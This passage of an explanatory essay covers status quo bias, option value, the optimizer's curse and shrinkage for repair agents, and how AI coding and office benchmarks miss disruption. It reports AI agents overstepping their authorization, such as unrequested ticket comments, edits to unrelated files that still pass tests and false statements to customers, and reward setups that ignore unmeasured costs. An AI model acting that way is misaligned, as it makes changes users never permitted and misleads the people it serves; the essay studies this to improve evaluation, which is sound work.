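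*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses US measurement units as an example. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but the costs of switching might exceed the benefits. The paper also considers a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's current heights, so the treatment would impose costs without any obvious benefit.

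These costs are easy to exaggerate. Bostrom and Ord point out that a society bears the cost of a transition once, while the benefits can be permanent, and that schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. Reliance on a flaw can also grow, which is a reason to fix it early. Suppose a function has a misspelled name, and correcting it would save programmers one minute a month for five years. Five programs use the function, and each takes four minutes to update, so correcting the name now takes 20 minutes and saves 60. If one more program starts using the function each month, then after a year the correction would take 68 minutes and save only 48, so it would no longer be worth making.

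### The value of the particular thing

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues that some things are worth keeping even when a replacement would be better. He mainly defends the view that people should value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. He also considers a person's special relation to a thing, and the idea that people must accept some things as given.

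*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) illustrates the view with the biblical story of Job. God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children are as good as the old ones, Job has reason to regret the loss.

Cohen's bias is not absolute. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses it as a threshold. If *x* and *y* are the values of the existing thing and its replacement, the replacement is justified only if:

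*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Here Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for already existing. If a building is worth 100 and its Δ is 20, only a replacement worth more than 120 justifies demolishing it, even if demolition and construction are free.

Bader objects that the replacement gets its own Δ as soon as it exists. Suppose a city can replace a building with one worth 115 or one worth 130, and every existing building has a Δ of 20. The city should choose the one worth 130. But if it builds the one worth 115 by mistake, it should then keep it, because switching would gain only 15, less than the Δ of 20. The mistake no longer needs correcting, even though nothing about the buildings has changed. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect, not additional value. An agent would then need a rule against some replacements, rather than another cost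 to subtract.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the argument. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachment to what they have. Breaking an attachment is painful, and people who always look for improvements may be less happy than people who are content. Attachment also explains why people may want to bring back something they recently lost, and why that wish fades. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends a version that, according to Quigley, rests on what is good for the valuable thing itself.

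Cohen's argument applies only to things with value of their own, so it gives no reason to keep a misspelled function name, though it may give a reason to keep the sentences of a memoir. An editing agent that replaces each sentence with a slightly better one could produce a better book, but the author would lose the book they wrote.

### Is it only status quo bias?

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% wanted the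 more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, but that decreasing it wouldn't make things better, they should explain why the present level can't be improved. Most levels are not local optima (better than the levels just above and below), so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Failing to give an explanation is grounds for suspecting bias, but it doesn't prove that the present level is wrong.

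A team might refuse to let an agent change a server's 30-second time limit to either 20 or 40 seconds. Option value justifies this refusal only if the change is hard to undo and the team expects to learn something by waiting, but a time limit is usually easy to change back. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it either because, as Bostrom and Ord point out, unexpected consequences can be good as well as bad.

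If the team argues that earlier engineers must have had a reason for choosing 30 seconds, the strength of the argument depends on whether that reason still applies. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution. The human heart is probably close to its best size relative to the body, because evolution would have corrected a worse one. A sweet tooth, however, was useful when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity. Likewise, 30 seconds may be close to ideal if engineers tuned it for today's traffic, but not if they tuned it for machines the company has since scrapped.

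Reliance passes the test if changing the limit in either direction would break other programs. Thirty seconds still may not be the best limit, but a better one is worth adopting only if its benefits exceed the transition costs. People can also exaggerate those costs, so Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test, which they illustrate with human intelligence.

In a thought experiment by Bostrom and Ord, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe, permanent treatment can raise intelligence just enough to compensate, so people take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there would be a strong case for the treatment even if there had never been any poison. People who refuse to add poison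 have already taken the costs of adjusting to higher intelligence into account.

For height, the test can give the opposite result. If something were about to make people shorter, it might be worth giving them growth hormone to prevent that. If the threat then disappeared, it might be worth stopping the hormone so people didn't outgrow their buildings and cars. In that case, the transition costs are a good enough reason to keep the present height.

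Cohen's bias also passes the reversal test, according to Nebel, because a change in either direction can destroy or degrade something valuable that exists. But this defense applies to every valuable thing, so we can't use it to decide how large Δ should be. Nebel accepts that other reasons may outweigh it. The time limit isn't valuable for its own sake, so the defense doesn't apply to it.

The reversal test works only for quantities that can go up or down, so it would not have helped the agent decide whether to delete the old data table.

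### Counting each reason once

If an agent already predicts the consequences of its actions well, a separate bonus for leaving things alone may count the same value twice.

| Reason to leave things alone | Where a full account of consequences includes it | When it needs its own term |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | The value of waiting and deciding later | When the agent only compares acting now with never acting |
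| Information in the existing state | The probability that a change will do harm | Never |
| Reliance | The costs to people and systems that have adapted | When the objective leaves out costs to others |
| Value of the particular thing | The distress of people attached to it | When the designer accepts a bias beyond those effects |

The deletion example already included the first three. The agent could have estimated the 20% risk from signs in the existing state, such as how often people had opened the table. The 600 minutes were the time that people who relied on the data would lose, and comparing deletion with waiting accounted for option value. An extra penalty for deleting old data would count the same risk twice.

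An agent that does need a term for option value can still easily use the wrong number, because economists measure it in two ways. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much more the decision is worth when the agent can wait than when it must choose now or never. In this example, that is 144 − 80, or 64 minutes. Arrow and Fisher's measure, which economists usually call quasi-option value, is the value of what the agent learns if it waits. Waiting and then deleting without the audit would be worth 180 − 120, or 60 minutes, so the value of learning from the audit is 144 − 60, or 84 minutes.

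In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that they can differ. An agent that subtracted the 64 minutes from the 80-minute gain as a penalty for acting would be left with 16 minutes and would wrongly delete the table. Under Traeger's rule for Dixit and Pindyck's measure, the agent should postpone whenever that measure is above zero. The penalty to compare with the 80 minutes is the full value of waiting, 144 minutes, which is the sum of the 84 minutes and the 60 that a delayed deletion would gain without the audit.

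It is harder to say how much Cohen's bias should add to Δ. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. If an agent already values an old building this way, Δ should cover only the part of the bias that historical significance doesn't explain. Better predictions can't determine how large that part is. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it sometimes means turning down a replacement that really is better.

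## Why should small estimated gains be marked down before acting?

Most of the thresholds so far compare a known benefit with a known cost. When an agent can only estimate the benefits and picks the actions with the highest estimates, it will tend to pick actions whose benefits it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this effect with three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. All three estimates are negative only one time in eight, so the highest is usually above zero. It averages 0.85, and an analyst who takes it at face value will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage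 in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the option that looks best then often is the best. The original paper understated the remaining disappointment because of a simulation error. The table gives some of the figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Corrected figure | Chance of choosing the best option |
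|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overly optimistic valuation and doesn't mean the decision was bad. If all three estimates are equally noisy and the analyst has to choose one option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

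The curse does change the decision when the agent knows some options' values more precisely than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of those labels is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

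For a repair agent, leaving things alone always has a net gain of exactly zero. The agent compares that zero with a noisy estimate of a repair's net gain, so an overestimate can lead it to act when it shouldn't.

### Accepting anything above a cutoff

This can happen even when options don't compete with one another. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) is named for the overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A similar bias appears in 2007 work by Gelman and two colleagues on a series of separate decisions between two options. The repair agent is in this situation because it decides about each fault separately.

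Suppose an agent examines 1,000 possible repairs, none of which would save any time. Its estimates of the time saved follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, and each repair takes half an hour to review. About 500 of the estimates will be above zero, and these will average 0.80 hours, because the positive half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations. The agent expects those 500 repairs to save about 400 hours in total, but each one it makes loses the half hour spent on review.

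| Cutoff for the estimate (hours) | Repairs made | Average estimate (hours) | Actual saving (hours) | Review time lost (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.80 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 309 | 1.14 | 0 | 154 |
| 1 | 159 | 1.53 | 0 | 79 |
| 2 | 23 | 2.37 | 0 | 11 |

Even the agent in the second row, which has a net objective, wastes 154 hours. A higher cutoff lets fewer worthless repairs through, but those that pass have higher estimated gains.

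### Marking the estimate down

Usually some repairs are worth making, and the agent has to work out how much of each estimate to believe. Suppose that true gains follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of *τ*². The agent's estimate adds an independent error with a variance of *σ*²:

estimate = true gain + error

The estimates then have a variance of *τ*² + *σ*². The best straight-line prediction of the true gain from the estimate has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the estimate. The covariance is *τ*², because the error is unrelated to the true gain. When both follow bell curves, no other prediction does better, so:

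expected gain = estimate × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate toward what the agent expected before measuring. Section 3 used the same formula for the small company's new form. If acting costs *C*, the agent should act only when the expected gain exceeds *C*, which means:

estimate > *C* × (1 + *σ*²/*τ*²)

Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of one hour, errors have a standard deviation of two hours, and a review takes half an hour. The agent should multiply each estimate by 1/5 and act only on estimates above 2.5 hours. An estimated saving of two hours implies an expected saving of 24 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes the review takes.

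The cutoff also depends on the prior mean. If repairs do slightly more harm than good on average, say a loss of 0.2 hours before review, the agent should shrink its estimates toward −0.2 instead of zero. This raises the cutoff from 2.5 to 3.3 hours.

### Why shrinkage doesn't replace the cost

The next table shows what four agents would achieve on average with 1,000 possible repairs under these assumptions. All figures except the number of repairs are in hours.

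| What the agent allows for | Cutoff | Repairs made | Actual saving | Review time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 500 | 178.4 | 250.0 | −71.6 |
| Shrinkage only | 0 | 500 | 178.4 | 250.0 | −71.6 |
| Review cost only | 0.5 | 412 | 174.0 | 205.8 | −31.8 |
| Both | 2.5 | 132 | 95.5 | 65.9 | 29.6 |

Shrinkage alone prevents no repairs here, because a fifth of a positive estimate is still positive. The agent that only shrinks its estimates correctly predicts that its repairs will save 178 hours, but it ignores the 250 hours of review. The agent that only counts the review expects a net gain of 664 hours but loses 32, and only the agent that does both saves time overall.

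Charging 2.5 hours per repair without shrinkage would give the same cutoff, but this works only if all estimates are equally noisy. If a repair's estimate has an error of half an hour, the right cutoff is 0.625 hours, and the 2.5-hour charge would block many good repairs. Shrinkage also gives the agent a reason to measure more carefully. Halving the error from two hours to one would lower the cutoff to one hour and raise the net gain from about 30 hours to 100, before accounting for the extra measurement.

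Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, separates the two corrections in a model of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. In the model, a product team gets credit for the estimated gains of the features it launches. The team responsible for the whole product also bears a cost for each launch, because features interact and need maintenance. In this section's notation, the gap between the team's credit and the real net gain is:

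gap per test = *C* × (probability of launch) + *φ*(*z*) × *σ*²/√(*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *z* is the distance from the prior mean to the cutoff, in standard deviations of the estimate, and *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. For the agent that makes neither correction, the gap is 964 hours, of which 250 come from leaving the action cost out of the objective and 714 come from noise. Shrinkage removes the 714 hours, but the other 250 remain until the objective includes the action cost.

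### What happened at Amazon

Rewarding people for raw estimates also affects which tests they run. In Kessler's model, running more tests leaves less data for each one, so the estimates get noisier. A team can exploit this by running many rough tests and collecting credit for the lucky ones. As tests become cheaper, the team shifts toward running as many as possible on the least ambitious ideas. Kessler suggests that automation and AI could strengthen this incentive. An agent rewarded for its own raw estimates would have a similar reason to measure badly.

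In 2024, Amazon switched from nearly raw estimates to properly shrunken ones in its scoring for one part of its customer-facing product. Kessler compared the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by more than 30%. True effects also varied more, which suggests that teams were trying bolder ideas. Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%, assuming no cost per launch, even though teams launched less than half as many features.

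The managers changed their launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain all of this. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. But another part of the product, which kept raw scoring, showed no similar improvement, and the number of tests there went up.

### Where the prior comes from

To shrink an estimate, the agent needs to know how much true gains vary, which it can work out from enough past cases. For example, if the estimated savings in those cases have a variance of 5 and their errors have a known variance of 4, the true savings have a variance of 1.

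*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways to mark down estimated gains. In one, Coey and Cunningham randomly split each past test into two smaller tests and learn to predict the result of one from the other. Luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so the prediction shows how much of an apparent gain is real.

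A bad prior can make the adjustment useless. Before 2024, Amazon's central testing team applied shrinkage to its estimates, but Kessler reports that its prior had an implausibly large variance for true effects, so the adjusted figures were almost identical to the raw ones.

Records can also mislead an agent if they cover only the repairs it made. *Naive Calibration* (2022) describes an entrepreneur who has data only on projects she accepted. She accepted them because their estimated returns were high, so the estimates exceed the actual returns on average. She corrects for this by raising her standard for accepting projects. The estimates for projects that pass the higher standard are even more exaggerated, so she raises it again.

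In the half-hour review example, suppose the agent starts with a cutoff of 0.5 hours and finds that its repairs save, on average, 1.7 hours less than estimated. If it adds this shortfall to the cost, the new cutoff is 2.2 hours. Repeating the correction gives 3.2 hours, and the cutoff eventually settles at about 5.4 hours, more than twice the correct value. The agent then makes about eight repairs per 1,000 instead of 132. It can avoid this by fitting a line that predicts actual savings from estimated ones, because selecting repairs by their estimates doesn't change the slope of that line.

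Suitable records often don't exist. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses this problem in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) by comparing a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

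Karnofsky points out that BeerAdvocate gives no formal reason for adding ten reviews rather than one or 100. For a deworming charity, it isn't even clear whether to use the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities. He concludes that people should adjust rough estimates, usually by more than they do, but can rarely do it well with an explicit formula.

Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, objects to calling this a Bayesian solution in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The method works for organizations with plenty of data on both past estimates and measured results. Without such data, he argues, it is a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a seemingly simple solution that causes more trouble than the original problem. Christian Smith also doubts that Karnofsky's intuitions amount to a prior. Anyone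 who can draw a prior can do the calculation, even if they can't justify the prior well. He recommends evaluating an option with several different models and favoring projects with results people can observe soon.

His objection is strongest for unusual decisions with distant results. An agent that makes thousands of similar repairs can measure the results within weeks. Even a rough guess at how much true gains vary can help it. If the agent in the example thinks the standard deviation of true gains is two hours when it is really one, it loses about two hours per 1,000 candidate repairs, compared with 32 if it doesn't shrink its estimates at all. If it guesses half an hour, it almost never acts, so it misses the possible 30-hour gain but loses nothing.

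### Corrections that don't need a prior

Several recent methods correct the bias using only the data at hand. The simplest uses one part of the data to choose an option and the rest to estimate its value. This removes the bias caused by random errors but leaves less data for each step.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) approximates how much of an estimate comes from the optimization fitting chance features of the data, then subtracts that amount, without splitting the data. In a test comparing investment strategies for 40 assets with 100 observations, the uncorrected estimates understated the risk, and splitting the data into five parts overstated it. The new method's estimates were accurate enough to identify the best strategy.

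No single correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several in simulated experiments. A form of data splitting had the least bias when the options were equally good, but the uncorrected estimate had the least when they differed greatly. The uncorrected estimates were also best for choosing between options that differed, because that choice depends only on the options' ranking.

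A repair agent has to know whether the gain exceeds the cost, so a ranking alone is not enough. Berman and colleagues warn that removing bias often makes an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a company can no longer tell whether the winner is worth switching to. Shrinking estimates toward a prior makes them less variable.

Splitting the data does not remove every error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied software that assigns refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. They built a simulated population in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60%. The same kind of model error can affect both the choice of cities and its evaluation, even when researchers train separate models on separate data.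 Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 used this kind of evaluation.

The real refugee software may still be useful. Bastani and colleagues report that its developers, after seeing the criticism, confirmed gains with a method that doesn't use a model to fill in missing outcomes. If people were assigned to cities at random, researchers can evaluate a policy from the outcomes of those who happened to get the city it would have chosen. A software team could similarly carry out a random half of the repairs an agent proposes and compare the results with the half it left undone.

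Repeating an estimate doesn't help much with shared errors either. Suppose the repair agent estimates each saving four times and averages the results. If the errors are independent, their standard deviation falls from two hours to one, and the agent can lower its cutoff to one hour and expect a net gain of 100 hours. But if all four estimates share half of their error variance because they come from the same model, the cutoff should be 1.75 hours. An agent that still uses a one-hour cutoff can then expect to gain only 37 hours, compared with 50 at the correct cutoff.

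### When large estimates deserve more belief

So far, shrinkage has multiplied every estimate by the same fraction. This is correct if true gains follow a bell curve, where very large gains almost never occur. In some fields, a few changes bring most of the benefit, so the distribution has fat tails. Large estimates are then more likely to reflect real gains, while small ones are probably luck.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, found very fat tails in about 1,500 experiments on Bing. Azevedo and colleagues (2019) used a similar distribution to calculate how large an estimate must be to justify a change, given the cost of making it. The table compares their cutoffs, in standard errors, with those for a bell curve that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data.

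| Cost of making the change, as an equivalent improvement | Cutoff with fat tails | Cutoff with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | 5.69 |

With fat tails, even a tiny cost raises the cutoff sharply, above the 1.96 that a significance test requires. An estimated improvement must be about 0.054% to justify a cost of 0.01%, more than five times the cost, but only about 0.081% to justify a cost of 0.05%. An agent that wrongly assumed a bell curve would make many small changes not worth making and reject some large ones that are.

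Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that when tails are fat enough, an agent should try many ideas with small tests, since even a rough test will reveal a huge success. Kessler's model, which assumes a bell curve, instead favors fewer and more precise tests than teams run when they get credit for raw estimates. Running many small tests also produces many lucky results, which makes shrinkage more important.

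Carl Shulman and Toby Ord raised the same issue with Karnofsky's argument in comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. They objected that a bell-curve prior makes extraordinary successes practically impossible. Someone who held such a prior could not believe that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than a typical project, whatever the evidence. Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve was unreasonable for lives saved, but thought his conclusions would broadly hold for other distributions.

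His own example shows when a large estimate should count for less. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and someone makes a guess *X* whose error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The shrinkage formula then gives an expected value of *X*/(*X*² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when *X* is 1 and falls to about 0.1 when *X* is 10. If acting costs more than 0.5, no single guess of this kind can justify it, however large. Two independent guesses that agree can raise the expected value to 0.71.

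A very large estimate is therefore believable only if large gains are more common than large errors. In the Bing experiments, random assignment and millions of users kept the errors small and close to a bell curve. An agent's guess about what a repair will save has neither safeguard. If the agent estimates that a one-line change will save 500 hours, it should check that estimate by a different method before making the change.

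## Why do AI rewards and benchmarks score outcomes but not disruption?

Developers train AI agents with rewards and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. Most rewards and benchmark scores are gross objectives, because they leave out most of the disruption an agent's changes cause other people.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a widely used benchmark for repairing software, from 12 popular Python projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks pairs an issue, usually a bug report, with the project's code from before a human developer resolved it. The agent reads both and writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

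To grade the patch, the benchmark's software resets the project to its old state, adds the tests that came with the human fix, applies the patch and runs the tests. The result depends on two lists of tests, those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both times.

score = 1 if every test on both lists passes, otherwise 0

Any change that doesn't make one of these tests fail therefore doesn't lower the score. Suppose two agents fix a bug with the same three lines, and one also renames 40 variables in other files. If the tests still pass, both agents score 1, though a reviewer would need much longer to read the patch with the renames.

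The second list does penalize one kind of disruption, breaking something that worked. But it can miss some breakage, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed for the original fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on passing patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

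Wang and colleagues also had a language model write new tests to compare the behavior of each passing patch with that of the human fix, and these tests found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 27.3% changed more behavior than the human fix did. Extra changes aren't always mistakes, and they judged only 28.6% of the 77 to be certainly wrong. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes a more obvious excess, in which patches changed files or functions unrelated to the issue and still passed.

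Newer benchmarks have harder tasks but similar scoring. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents must pass new tests without breaking existing functions, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) likewise describes success on SWE-bench as a patch that applies and passes the associated tests.

### What maintainers do with passing patches

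In March 2026, researchers published an experiment comparing these scores with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models as if they were real contributions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

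The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first reason is a failure to do the job, so the 24 points don't measure disruption alone. Before the review, the researchers also deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, which hid some of the disruption.

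The researchers don't conclude that agents can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

### Checking the final state

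Benchmarks for office and web tasks often check the state of a database or website after the agent finishes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) cites WebArena, which tests web navigation, and τ-bench, which tests customer service, as benchmarks that focus on reaching the correct end state.

Such a check detects disruption only in the part of the state it covers. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and the agent cancels the whole weekly series. The agent will pass if the check looks only for the canceled meeting, but fail if it compares the entire calendar.

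*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Its software compares the entire database before and after each run and lists everything the agent added, deleted or altered. Each change must be one the task calls for or involve a field the task ignores, such as a timestamp. Any other change fails the whole task. The best of nine models passed 76% of the tasks and the worst passed 29%, though these figures don't show how many failures came from such changes.

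Even a full comparison cannot detect anything that isn't recorded in the database. Cao and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts of successful τ-bench runs for problems such as broken rules, ignored preferences and false statements to customers. It found violations in 27–78% of these runs, depending on the model and the type of task. Many of the violations were misstatements rather than unwanted changes. GPT-5, which judged the transcripts, was also one of the three models tested.

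### Listing what the user permitted

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark that marks success and unwanted changes separately. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each has an authorization set, a list of the changes that the user's request permits. The marking software goes through the agent's actions and picks out every change that isn't on the list:

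unauthorized changes = changes made − (changes on the list + routine bookkeeping)

The only bookkeeping it allows is marking an email as read when the agent also does something else with it, such as replying.

In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a technical fault. The office also has an open support ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models replied to the client and then added an unrequested comment to the ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have recorded a success.

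Each model tried each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

The 12.8% mixes two kinds of failure. In 45 of the tasks the request is ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two of her emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the authorization set is empty and any change is a breach. These tasks have no goal conditions, so all 495 runs on them automatically count as meeting the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 "successful" runs with a breach. Without them the share falls to 4.1% (60 of 1,477 runs), which is the better estimate of how often an agent does a clearly described job but also makes unauthorized changes.

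Success rates are a poor guide to which models overstep. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

SABench counts breaches without weighting them by severity. A stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer, although a label records whether people outside the organization could see the change. An agent that leaves ten harmless comments therefore looks worse than one that sends a single damaging email.

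If a benchmark doesn't weigh breaches against completed tasks, it's also hard to judge whether a precaution is worthwhile. In a follow-up on 115 tasks, the researchers told models to ask before making risky changes. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with a breach fell by 13 percentage points, but the share that met the goal fell by 16.6 points, so the precaution is worthwhile only if an average breach does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the break-even ratio is 0.75. Both ratios may be too high, because in SABench the user can't answer the agent's question, so the agent can't go on to finish the task.

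### Why most benchmarks leave disruption out

Outcomes are easy to check. The projects in SWE-bench already had tests, so Jimenez and colleagues could mark patches without anyone reading them. But this only partly explains why disruption goes unscored, because some signs of it are just as easy to measure. A patch already lists every line it changes, and *Agent-Diff* compares its databases automatically. A few developers have put edit size into training rewards, as a later section describes.

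Measuring disruption also requires a baseline and a list of permitted changes. The baseline is easy in a benchmark, since every run starts from the same saved state and only the agent changes it. The list is harder to write. When three people judged 106 possible changes from SABench tasks, they reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times.

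For code, the list is even harder to write, because many different patches can fix the same bug and a list based on the human fix would reject some good ones. Tests already have this problem. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and one of the four main faults is tests that require details missing from the instructions. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

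The same change also disrupts some users more than others. One manager would welcome the extra comment on the ticket, while another would have to explain it to an auditor. No benchmark can set a penalty for changes that suits everyone, but omitting the penalty sets it to zero, which suits very few people. Disagreement about the rules may also matter less for comparing agents than for measuring how often they overstep. When *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted only the breaches that outsiders could see, the breach rate halved to 7.6%, but the models ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.83).

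The way researchers select tasks can also prevent a benchmark from testing whether agents make unnecessary changes. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes and kept only those that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that turned at least one failing test into a passing one. This makes the marking more reliable, but it also means that every task needs a change, so an agent that submits nothing always scores zero. In Horvitz's terms, the probability that the user wants help is always 1. An agent can therefore do well without learning when to leave the code alone. Real issues include duplicates, misunderstandings and bugs that someone has already fixed. The next section looks at FixedBench, which tests whether agents recognize when no change is needed.

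Early agents were also so weak that disruption hardly mattered. The best model in the original SWE-bench results, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, so the main question was whether a model could fix anything at all. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When most agents can fix most bugs, the disruption they cause accounts for more of the difference between them.

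### What happens to the costs an objective omits

Economists have studied this problem in human jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Factory workers who are paid for each item they produce may neglect the machines.

Suppose a worker will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the employer divides them. The value of the day's work is the hours spent on production multiplied by the hours spent on maintenance. With a fixed wage, the employer can ask for four hours of each, which gives a value of 16. If the employer adds a bonus for output, however small, the worker moves every hour to production, because only production earns the bonus, and the value drops to zero. In a model like this, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract has no bonus,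 even if the employer can measure output perfectly.

The result holds only if the worker is willing to do some maintenance without extra pay. A language model may have picked up similar habits from human examples, but a reward for passing tests does nothing to preserve them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can restrict what workers do when they can't measure it well. A coding agent, for example, could be blocked from editing files outside certain folders.

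*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to AI. One of its examples, from a 1994 paper by George Baker and colleagues, closely resembles automated repair. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs are necessary. The garage can easily count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis.

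Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards leave things out for many of the same reasons contracts do. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing more terms takes effort, and some things are too hard to verify. In an example they take from earlier AI safety work, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract and the person expects to pay for breakages or lose the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms. A fixed penalty for side effects wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

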